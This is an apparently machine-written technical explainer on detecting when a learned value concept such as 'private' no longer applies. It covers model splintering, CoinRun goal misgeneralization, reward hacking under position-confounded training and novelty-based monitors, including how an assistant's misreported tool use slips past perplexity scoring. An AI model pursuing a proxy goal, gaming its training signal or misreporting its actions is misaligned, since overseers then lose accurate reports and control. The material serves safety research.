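# Detecting when a learned value concept no longer applies to the situation at hand

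## What it means for a learned value concept to stop applying

People want AI systems to take account of concepts such as harm, consent and privacy, but nobody has written a complete definition of any of them, so developers teach them by example. A person labels some documents private and others not, or picks the less harmful of two answers, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs match those judgements. The result is a value concept, meaning a learned concept that bears on what the system should pursue or avoid. The examples come from a limited range of situations in which the features that make up the concept usually occur together. Outside that range, some features may occur without the others. The system still uses its learned rule to produce an answer, but that answer may have little to do with what people meant by the concept.

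Detecting that a value concept has stopped applying is a smaller task than deciding what to do about it. An assistant with a working detector could pause or hand the case to a person, even if no one had settled in advance what privacy requires there. The subject draws on statistics, where researchers have long studied out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. It also draws on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

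### A records assistant and four cases

Suppose an office trains an AI assistant to handle its records. The assistant must learn which documents are private so that it doesn't send them outside the office. In training, every private document was marked confidential and concerned somebody's health, and none of the others had either property. After training, the assistant encounters four kinds of cases.

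- Case A: a health record with a confidential mark.
- Case B: the same sort of record, marked in the same way, but in a language absent from the training documents.
- Case C: a health record without a mark, or a canteen menu with one.
- Case D: a health condition that the assistant has inferred from someone's shopping data.

At least four candidate meanings of "private" fit the training documents perfectly. The word could mean marked, about health, both, or either. These meanings give different answers outside the training data.

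| Candidate meaning | Cases A and B | C: unmarked health record | C: marked menu | D: inferred condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked confidential | private | not private | private | not private |
| About someone's health | private | private | not private | depends on whether an inference counts |
| Both | private | not private | not private | not private |
| Either | private | private | private | depends on whether an inference counts |

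Case B may look stranger to the assistant than any other case on the list, but all four rules agree on it and the concept still holds, so an alarm there would waste somebody's time. Case C looks ordinary, but the rules conflict. Any clerk could settle it in seconds if the assistant asked, since the health record is private and the menu is not.

Case D is harder, because the clerk may not know either. The inference is realistic. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) trained deliberately simple classifiers on the purchases of 4,248 US customers. They scored the classifiers by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC for predicting whether anyone in the household had diabetes was only 0.612, but it rose to 0.819 among people who lived alone and didn't share their account. Buying a sharps disposal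 container, a box for used needles, was associated with more than seven times the odds of diabetes.

According to Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *Say Something Else* (2026) takes as its starting point, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its social context, given who is involved, what sort of information it is and on what terms it passes. This is a sensible framing, but it doesn't settle whether a shopping list is a health record, because people often disagree about what counts as a violation, as the same paper notes. Their views can also change. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a phone app that passed a language model at most ten of each participant's photos, along with whatever contacts, calendar entries and location the participant allowed. The app then showed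 465 people what the model had inferred about them, and the experience changed what they said they would share in future. A label or consent that someone gave before seeing such inferences is therefore weak evidence of what they would say afterwards.

In cases C and D, the concept has splintered. The features that defined it no longer occur together, and several extensions of it fit the old examples equally well. A breakdown is a case in which a value concept has splintered and the agent's use of it can no longer be trusted. An assistant that happens to have learned the concept as "about someone's health" will get case C right, but case C still counts as a breakdown because no one could have told from the assistant's training record that it would.

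### Armstrong's account of splintering

The term "splintering" comes from Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who moved to Aligned AI to work on the problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, he describes a continuum that runs from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in ontology, the basic set of things a model represents the world as containing. After such a change, an old concept sometimes corresponds to a single new one. Sometimes it splits into several, as the everyday notion of temperature did when it became both a quantity in physics and a fact about how warm people feel.

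Concepts are fragile in this way because nearly all human concepts, except mathematical ones, are collections of correlated features, according to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote. It uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so it served well enough as the definition of death. Today, a police AI trained on that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons because they stop their patients' hearts during surgery.

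In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong formally writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as temperature or colour. E is the set of environments, each a combination of feature values, in which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, which lets one predict some features from others. For a gas, F might contain pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, E might cover ordinary laboratory conditions, and Q might express the ideal gas law.

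A second model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, refines M if it covers every environment that M covers, possibly in finer detail, and predicts at least as well. For example, adding the volume that the molecules occupy turns the ideal gas law into the van der Waals equation, which differs from gas to gas. The single environment "a litre of gas" becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A map q takes each fine-grained environment e′ and returns the corresponding coarse one by dropping the added detail.

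Now let R be a reward function on the coarse model, that is, a rule that scores each environment. To keep using it after the refinement, the system needs a reward function R′ on the finer model that respects the old scores:

R′(e′) = R(q(e′)), for every e′ that has a coarse counterpart.

Armstrong calls such an R′ a refactoring of R, though "carry-over" is plainer. The equation constrains R′ only where the coarse model has a counterpart, so it leaves R′ unconstrained in any environments that only the finer model can represent.

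Armstrong shows what goes wrong with a toy example borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. A factory sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow and contain vanadium. Suppose the original reward simply counts red objects. In a finer model that also represents texture, shape and glow, each of the following is a carry-over of it:

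a·red + b·smooth + c·cube + d·dark, with a + b + c + d = 1.

Every rube has all four features and scores 1, and every blegg has none and scores 0. Some rules in the family are perverse. For example, the rule with a = −1, b = ½, c = 1 and d = ½ penalises redness but still scores every rube and every blegg correctly. It even works when only an object's colour is visible, because the system can use Q to infer the other features from the colour.

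A refinement splinters the reward function when there are several natural ways to carry it over to the finer model and they disagree. The finer model has more features, but all the carry-overs agree as long as every object is a proper rube or a proper blegg. They disagree about the odd object in Armstrong's slides, a red, dark, furred egg with vanadium inside. Counting red things gives it a reward of 1, counting cubes gives it 0, and the perverse rule gives it −½.

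That definition depends on the word "natural". Without it, every refinement would splinter every reward, since one can always write a rule such as "count red objects, except this particular one". Armstrong asks that a natural carry-over be simple, but leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much error to tolerate, and suggests speaking of degrees of splintering instead of a sharp line. This leaves a gap for anyone building a detector, because the formalism does not supply the list of rival meanings to compare. An example Armstrong gives in the AXRP interview shows how long that list could be. Images show a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to predict the label. Which features matter depends on the later,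 unlabelled images, so the training data alone cannot determine which rival meanings deserve attention. The distinction between top and bottom matters if many of the later images pair a zero with a one, while a different distinction matters if they splice half of one digit onto half of another.

The formalism implies that an updated model has to be compared with the original training examples, not just with its previous version. Suppose the sorting system first moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently, while it still represents only colour. "Count red objects" carries over unambiguously. It does so again when the system later gains shape as a feature. But the original examples never distinguished counting red objects from counting cubes, and this ambiguity appears only when the final model is compared directly with the training environment. Similarly, an office that upgrades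 its records assistant every quarter and checks each version only against the one before could pass every check and still lose track of what "private" originally meant.

Model splintering happens when features or concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in another. Franklin and colleagues use "value splintering" for the case where this makes a reward function, goal or preference invalid. Much model splintering doesn't affect values. For example, if the office replaces paper files with a database, the concept "document" splinters into drafts, copies and versions, but this matters for privacy only if some candidate meanings of "privacy" now apply differently to a draft than to the final text. A detector that flagged every change in the assistant's model of the world would mostly report changes that don't affect values.

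### Two routes to the same trouble

One early reader of Armstrong's account objected that it combines two different things, leaving the training distribution and splintering in the formal sense. The reader argued that splintering is something a system does to itself, whereas leaving the distribution happens to it. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs will learn to tell them apart by colour. If it is then shown white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution and gets them wrong, but its features and probabilities have not changed. In most deep neural networks, the set of features, as the system's designers define it, never changes.

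Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since a remedy for one might also work for the other. The reader answered that the two problems call for different kinds of prevention. Someone worried about strange inputs might improve the environment or monitor what comes in, while someone worried about a system's own updates would have to change how the system learns. The reader agreed that the options are much the same once the system is in trouble, and warned against expecting uncertainty measures to catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that the aim was to automate the handling of such situations, with detection as one part of the process, and that detection is a matter of degree.

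The reader was right about the distinction, and the records assistant shows why it matters to builders. In case C, the documents changed: somebody filed a health record without marking it, while the assistant's model of the world stayed the same. Case D can arise without any new kind of document. The shopping data may have been in the archive all along, harmless while the assistant could not draw conclusions from it, but the same file becomes a health record once a more capable version can. In Armstrong's example, pictures of smiling people are captioned "happy" and pictures of unsmiling people are captioned "sad". A system that learns to edit captions can produce a mismatch between caption and expression that never appeared in its inputs. A monitor that checks only the inputs would miss this change, and such cases will become more common as a system's abilities grow after training.

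Even if we treat splintering as a matter of degree, someone still has to choose the level at which the assistant must stop and ask.

### CoinRun

The best-known laboratory demonstration of features that occur together in training but later separate uses CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents avoided enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

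In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy, a goal that coincided with the intended one in training but no longer does. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with capability failure, in which an agent gets stuck or flails. The contrast matters for detection because an agent pursuing the wrong goal can look as competent as one pursuing the right goal. In a separate test in a simple grid world, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing a goal. A policy that had lost its capability scored 0.07, while the policies that headed for the wrong place and the right place both scored 0.9999.

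The agents had two trained parts, a policy that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates peaked at the end wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. A single trained system therefore contained two different proxies for getting the coin, "get to the wall" and "go right". All three goals coincided in training, so the difference could not have shown up in any training score.

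In this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But this fix requires knowing beforehand which features to separate, and for a concept like "private" we often don't know that. Other researchers have since used CoinRun with agents that weigh competing reward functions and agents that can ask for help.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur outside games and reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it in general terms: two settings of a model's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, and the training method's built-in preferences and chance determine which one results. In one example, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown quantities each,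 in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When then given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" Asking had become the proxy, so the fact that an agent asks people questions does not by itself show that it has detected anything.

A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that if the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. Ambiguity in the training data makes this failure possible, but does not determine which proxy, if any, the agent learns.

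Some evidence suggests that the choice follows a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, some of them on two different goals in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in combinations that training had never covered. A single score per object correctly predicted which of the two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to influence the choice more than colour, and features rewarded in the first stage of training still had some influence after the second. Langosco's group had found the opposite preference in a different maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both are toy settings, and together they suggest that which feature the agent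 follows depends on the details of the training. They also count against waiting for confused behaviour to reveal a splintered concept, since these agents had orderly preferences about objects on which their training had given no guidance.

### How to score a detector

A detector assigns each case a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Three numbers describe how well it does. Recall is the share of real breakdowns that it flags. The false alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of sound cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real breakdowns.

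Suppose the records assistant handles 10,000 documents in a month. Of these, 9,400 resemble the training documents, 500 are ordinary items in an unfamiliar language (case B), 70 belong to case C and 30 to case D. A detector that responds mainly to unfamiliar-looking text might produce these alarms:

| | Documents | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble the training documents | 9,400 | 45 |
| Case B | 500 | 450 |
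| Case C | 70 | 10 |
| Case D | 30 | 20 |

Its false alarm rate is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%, and its recall is 30 out of 100. Its precision is 30 out of 525, or about 6%, so the staff would work through more than sixteen false alarms for each real failure. Nearly all the false alarms come from case B, where the text is new but the concept still applies. Most of the misses come from case C, where the concept no longer applies even though the text is familiar.

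Precision also depends on how common breakdowns are. With the same recall and false alarm rate, but 1,000 breakdowns among the 10,000 documents instead of 100, precision would be 40%. Precision measured on a test set with many breakdowns is therefore a very poor guide to precision in an office where they are rare. Recall is hard to calculate because someone must find the breakdowns that the detector missed. In case D, someone must also decide that disagreement among people counts as a breakdown.

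Researchers have tried four main ways to compute the score. Novelty detectors measure how much an input differs from the training data. Disagreement methods construct several candidate meanings of the concept and flag cases where those meanings conflict. Uncertainty methods use a model's estimate of how much a lack of data impairs its judgement. Methods based on internal representations examine a language model's internal activity for signs that it is applying a concept beyond the cases it learned from.

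## Measuring how unlike the training data a situation is

A builder can make a novelty detector without examples of breakdowns, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of breakdowns that haven't happened yet. The builder collects inputs that the system handles well, turns each one into numbers, and models how those numbers are distributed. A new input that fits this distribution poorly gets a high score. But the score measures only unfamiliarity, which may be unrelated to whether a concept still applies.

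### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PP = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity as a novelty score, treating high values as a sign of unfamiliar text. The language model was first trained further on safe conversations, so that ordinary conversations became easy to predict.

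Perplexity's weakness is that it averages over all tokens, so a few unusual ones barely change it. Take a 500-token record whose tokens have an average log-probability of −3, for a perplexity of about 20. If the log-probabilities of ten of those tokens drop to −10, the perplexity rises only to about 23. Feng and colleagues observed this dilution in conversations where an assistant misrepresented its use of software tools, since only a few tokens revealed the deception. In case C, a marked and an unmarked health record may differ by a single word, so their perplexities would hardly differ.

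### Mahalanobis distance

Other detectors use the numbers that a neural network computes internally on the way to its answer. The builder fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to these numbers for the training inputs. The cloud has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new input x is

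d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Because of the Σ⁻¹, a departure counts for more in directions where the training data varied little. Suppose that the records assistant's representation has just two features: x₁, how strongly a document reads as marked confidential, and x₂, how much it concerns health. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then reduces to

d² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19, where 0.19 = 1 − 0.9².

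The point (2, 2) is a clearly marked document about health. Its squared distance is 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, so it lies about 2.1 from the centre. The point (2, −2) is a marked document that has nothing to do with health, such as the canteen menu in case C. Its squared distance is 15.2/0.19 = 80, so it lies about 8.9 from the centre. Both points have a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the centre, and neither document has an unusual value on either feature. The menu is unusual only in how it combines the two values, and this sort of combination splinters a concept.

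In the office's actual training data, the two features always occurred together, so their correlation was 1, and a covariance matrix with perfectly correlated features has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adds 0.001, which puts the marked menu about 89 from the centre and leaves the marked health record at 2.0. An input with only one of two features is farther from the centre when those features occurred together more reliably in training.

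All of this assumes that the representation keeps both features, but a network that has learned to sort private documents from others needs only one. If it kept the mark and discarded the health content, the menu and the health record would both lie exactly 2 from the centre.

The safety filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures this distance from two centres, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, and flags any input that is far from both. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies the distance to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It computes a separate distance at each token position and keeps the largest, so a single unlikely feature can raise an alarm without being diluted as it would be in perplexity.

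Distance scores can also rank inputs backwards. The average squared distance of a group of inputs equals the squared distance of the group's centre plus the group's spread around it. A tight cluster of novel inputs can therefore score lower than widely scattered familiar inputs, even if its centre is farther away. Saghir found this with hate speech, using nine features that summarise how a small language model's representation of a text changes from layer to layer. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples could partly separate hateful from ordinary text with these features, with an AUC of 0.644. The distance score had an AUC of 0.444, worse than guessing. The same reversal appeared for irony, but not for spam or for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Without labelled examples of the novel group, a builder would not know whether the score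 was reversed.

### Nearest neighbours and Trust The Typical

A single Gaussian cloud describes data badly when they fall into several clumps. Nearest-neighbour methods drop the cloud and compare a new input with the k training inputs closest to it. A common version averages the cosine distance,

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ [1 − cos(h(x), h(xᵢ))],

where h(x) is the representation of x and the sum runs over those k neighbours. As *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes of robot monitoring, this score captures the local structure of the data, which a distance to one centre ignores.

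An input can be atypical even if it lies at the most probable point, the centre of the distribution. If inputs have 1,024 independent features, each with variance 1, almost every input lies about 32 from the centre (the square root of 1,024) and almost none lies near it. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, found the same pattern when they plotted 10,000 safe texts by their distance from the mean. They built a safety filter for language models on this idea, arguing that it is better to describe safe use well than to list every kind of harm.

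The filter trains on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. An encoder, a network that converts text into a vector, processes each prompt. Around each reference prompt the system draws the smallest ball that contains its k nearest neighbours among the references. Around each new prompt it draws a similar ball, using the other new prompts as neighbours. It then computes four numbers for the new prompt:

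- "Precision" is 1 if the prompt falls inside at least one reference ball and 0 if it doesn't.
- "Density" is the number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of references.
- "Recall" is the share of reference prompts that fall inside the new prompt's ball.
- "Coverage" is 1 if at least one reference prompt falls inside that ball.

Precision and recall here are different from the alarm measures of the same names. Three encoders give twelve numbers in total, and a statistical model fitted only to safe prompts scores how unusual those twelve numbers are. Recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch.

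Ganguly and colleagues evaluated the filter by setting its threshold to catch 95% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark and measuring how many safe prompts it flagged. The table compares the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around a single class, with the best competing system on each benchmark. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity scorer, and PolyGuard and Llama Guard are models trained to recognise harmful content.

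| Benchmark | Safe prompts flagged by Trust The Typical | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard) |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

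The paper's headline result is a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval compared with DuoGuard, another safety model. The reduction is still about 26-fold compared with Perspective API.

The bigger problem is that the test's safe and harmful prompts differed in source and style as well as in harm. The safe prompts came from a held-out part of the general corpus, while the harmful ones came from each benchmark. A tweet looks unlike an instruction to a chatbot whether it is insulting or friendly. Superficial differences can account for much of a high AUC. When Saghir compared spam only with ordinary messages of similar length, the AUC of one published type of score fell from 0.919 to 0.530. The filter's poor result on XSTest fits this explanation, because the harmful questions there closely resemble harmless ones. Its AUC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in fourteen languages is open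 to the same doubt, since an unfamiliar language could produce much of that score by itself.

### Random network distillation and FIPER

Random network distillation (RND) takes an odd route to the same goal. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, invented it to reward game-playing agents for reaching new places, though the same score can also restrain a search for high reward. They start with a target network g whose weights are random and never change, so that its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. They then train a second network, f, to reproduce those outputs on familiar inputs. The novelty score is the error of the imitation:

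s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖².

The error is small on inputs like those f was trained on and larger on unfamiliar ones. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, f was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the training set contained, the lower the error on new examples of it.

Training f to copy a fixed target network g avoids errors caused by randomness. If f had to predict what happens next in a game, its error would stay high in front of a television showing static, however familiar the television was. The output of g has no such randomness, and a suitable f can copy it, so the remaining error mostly reflects a lack of similar examples. However, a well-trained f might copy g perfectly on all inputs, and the detector would then fail to flag unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues raised this concern and answered that ordinary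 training didn't generalise that far in the digit experiment, which is reassuring but narrow evidence.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing theory. It proves that, for infinitely wide networks, RND's expected error equals, up to a constant factor, the variance among networks trained from different random starting points. That variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. RND doesn't use labels either, so it would give the same scores if the office had sorted its documents by typeface instead of by privacy. The raw score also has no natural scale. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance, so a builder has to learn from known cases what counts as high.

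*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a robot monitor that combines RND with a second signal. The robots learn tasks by imitating demonstrations and can often cope with moderately new conditions, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would be useless. FIPER applies RND to the robot's own encoding of its camera images and adds up the scores over a sliding window, because a brief oddity rarely matters. It also samples a batch of possible next movements and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Entropy works better than variance here because a robot that could pick up any of three blocks will produce very different movements even when nothing is wrong. The variance of those movements is high, but their entropy stays low because they fall into three tight groups. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals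 exceed their thresholds, which it calibrates on 10 to 50 successful runs per task.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They induced failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks. Averaged over the tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RND alone and 0.74 for entropy alone. When either signal could raise an alarm by itself, under the same type of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. The researchers chose the window lengths and threshold types that did best on these same five tasks, for both FIPER and its rivals, so all these figures probably overstate performance somewhat.

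FIPER comes with a proof that the chance of a false alarm on a new successful run is bounded under familiar conditions. The proof doesn't guarantee that FIPER will catch failures, and it doesn't cover the threshold type used for the headline results. With a threshold type the proof covers, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.78 and false alarms fell to 16%, but recall dropped to 72% and the alarms came later.

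For value concepts, a more serious limitation is that FIPER's second signal measures hesitation. The robots in these tests failed because they could no longer do the task, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal, like those in CoinRun, may not hesitate. Under FIPER's rule, its confident movements could cancel an alarm raised by the unfamiliar scene.

### Why novelty is a different property from breakdown

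The value concept still applies in case B, where the situation is novel, but breaks down in case C, where hardly anything is new. To measure how many false alarms cases like B can cause, Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. A monitor that included a Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of the translated conversations, and one that used perplexity instead flagged 10.9%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of OOD detection itself. Distance-based methods measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, not whether the input comes from another distribution, and the two can differ in at least two ways.

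One problem is that the network may never have learned the features that matter. The researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The classifier hadn't needed to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped heavily in its representation, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of only 0.537. A better distance measure can't fix this, because the representation lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

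The other is that a representation can contain too many irrelevant features. Suppose we add 1,000 of them to the two features in the worked example. An ordinary document now has a squared distance of about 1,000, give or take 45, and the marked menu has about 1,080. The menu stood out clearly with two features, but now it is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to use the novel data to find those directions, and the directions that helped with one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

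Their objection extends to methods that estimate how probable an input is, as perplexity does. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel data follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of novel to familiar probability is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the best detector flags large values. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and +2 are equally improbable, and flagging improbable values gives an AUC of about 0.86. Under a wrong model centred far to the left, larger values are less probable, so the same method reaches the best possible AUC of about 0.92. A more accurate model of the familiar data can therefore make detection worse if the novel data differ in one particular direction.

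Knowing that an input comes from a different distribution, which is what Li and colleagues want a detector to establish, does not settle whether a value concept still applies to it. A perfect OOD detector would correctly flag case B, and the staff would still have wasted their time. Case B is only mildly unfamiliar, and Li and colleagues also point out that people often want a model to handle such inputs well instead of flagging them.

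### What no detector can guarantee

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector trained only on familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance as its data grow. The guarantee has to hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in some permitted set. If the set contains all possible pairs, no method can meet it, because the two distributions can overlap. When the same document could come from either distribution, the right answer depends on how often each produces it, and familiar examples contain no information about the novel one.

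In the longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that even without overlap, the guarantee fails under mild conditions for families of rules with limited capacity on an unlimited range of inputs, although limited capacity is normally what makes ordinary classification learnable. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. A guarantee is possible if inputs are bounded, only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and, for each of them, a single rule does nearly as well as possible both on the familiar data and on every kind of novelty that might accompany it. A builder probably couldn't check that last condition without already knowing what kinds of novelty to expect.

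Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, offer assumptions that are easier to picture. Suppose every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from the whole region of familiar inputs. Then anything within τ of a training example must be familiar, and the detector can flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as training examples fill the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the builder can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough. This detector is a nearest-neighbour method with a fixed threshold, so the theorem describes when that simple method is safe. Detection can also be learned if the familiar and novel regions don't overlap and either the familiar or the novel probabilities change smoothly from one point to the next.

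Neither assumption clearly holds for the records assistant. A marked menu may differ from a training menu by one word, which is less than the difference between two ordinary menus. Whether there is a gap between marked and ordinary menus depends on how they are represented. Case D is worse, because the shopping file could have been a training document, correctly labelled "not private" when nobody could infer anything from it. The new case would then overlap completely with the old one, so no detector that reads only the file could flag one without flagging the other.

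### Where the signal helps, and the effect of scale

Novelty scores are most useful when the concept's breakdown comes with a visible change in the input and the representation reflects that change, as in the two-feature example. They are poor at detecting small changes in familiar text, and they cannot detect changes in what the assistant can infer from that text.

False alarms from case B are comparatively easy to fix. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data of Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor cut the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%. The same fix is risky in case C. If the office adds marked menus and unmarked health records to the familiar set until the correlation between the two features falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the distance of the marked menu drops from 8.9 to 4. The distance drops because such documents have become common,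 whether or not anyone has decided which of them are private.

Larger models help to some extent. They learn more features, so they are less likely to have discarded the one that matters. Feng and colleagues found that monitors with a novelty score improved as the underlying models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But the gains in image recognition were slow. On a difficult set of novel images, even the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, left more than 5% error that no detector using its features could remove. Irrelevant features also remained a problem at every size. Scale doesn't help with case D, where the file itself hasn't changed.

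## Finding situations where rival readings of the training data disagree

A disagreement detector compares candidate meanings with each other and raises an alarm where their answers differ, whereas a novelty detector compares new documents with old ones. In the records office, "marked confidential" and "about someone's health" agree on the training documents and in case B (an unfamiliar language), but they conflict in case C (a missing or misplaced mark). The disagreement detector would therefore flag the 70 documents in case C and ignore the 500 in case B, which is nearly the opposite of what the novelty detector did in the earlier example.

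But someone has to supply the rival rules. Anyone can write down both rules for the records office, because that example has only two features. For a real concept, the candidate rules have to be derived from the training data, and ordinary training produces only one.

### Why ordinary training yields a single reading

Training data are underspecified when several rules fit them equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a thin drain inserted as treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and it will then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. Formally, the paper considers the set of all rules whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small ε. Any two rules in this set make nearly identical predictions on such data, so we cannot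 use test scores from the same source to choose between them.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that when the misleading feature behaves the same way in every training environment, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Correct labels don't help either. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were in position A. The model learned to choose by position even though every training item was factually right.

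When several rules fit the training data, neural networks tend to learn the simplest one, a tendency called simplicity bias. One standard test uses images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the training images, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, and the digit is much easier to learn than the vehicle. When digits and vehicles are then paired at random, ordinary classifiers recognise the vehicle no better than chance.

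The usual way to get a second reading of the training data is to train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Developers also do this with reward models. But the networks share a bias towards simple rules, so they tend to give the same answers. Lee and colleagues measured this on Waterbirds-CC, a set of bird photographs in which every training picture shows a land bird on land or a waterbird on water, while the test pictures also include the two mismatched combinations. An ordinary ensemble of two networks had a worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations goes worst, of 34.8%. Using labelled test-like pictures to pick the better of two independently trained networks raised it only to 36.0%, evidently because neither network had learned to classify the pictures by the bird itself.

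Measuring a single network's uncertainty fails for a related reason. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that request labels for the cases they are least sure about. A classifier that has learned to identify birds by their background confidently misclassifies a waterbird standing on land, so it never requests a label for that picture. In the paper's two-feature simulation, such a system used its requests on uncertain cases that it already classified correctly.

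### DivDis

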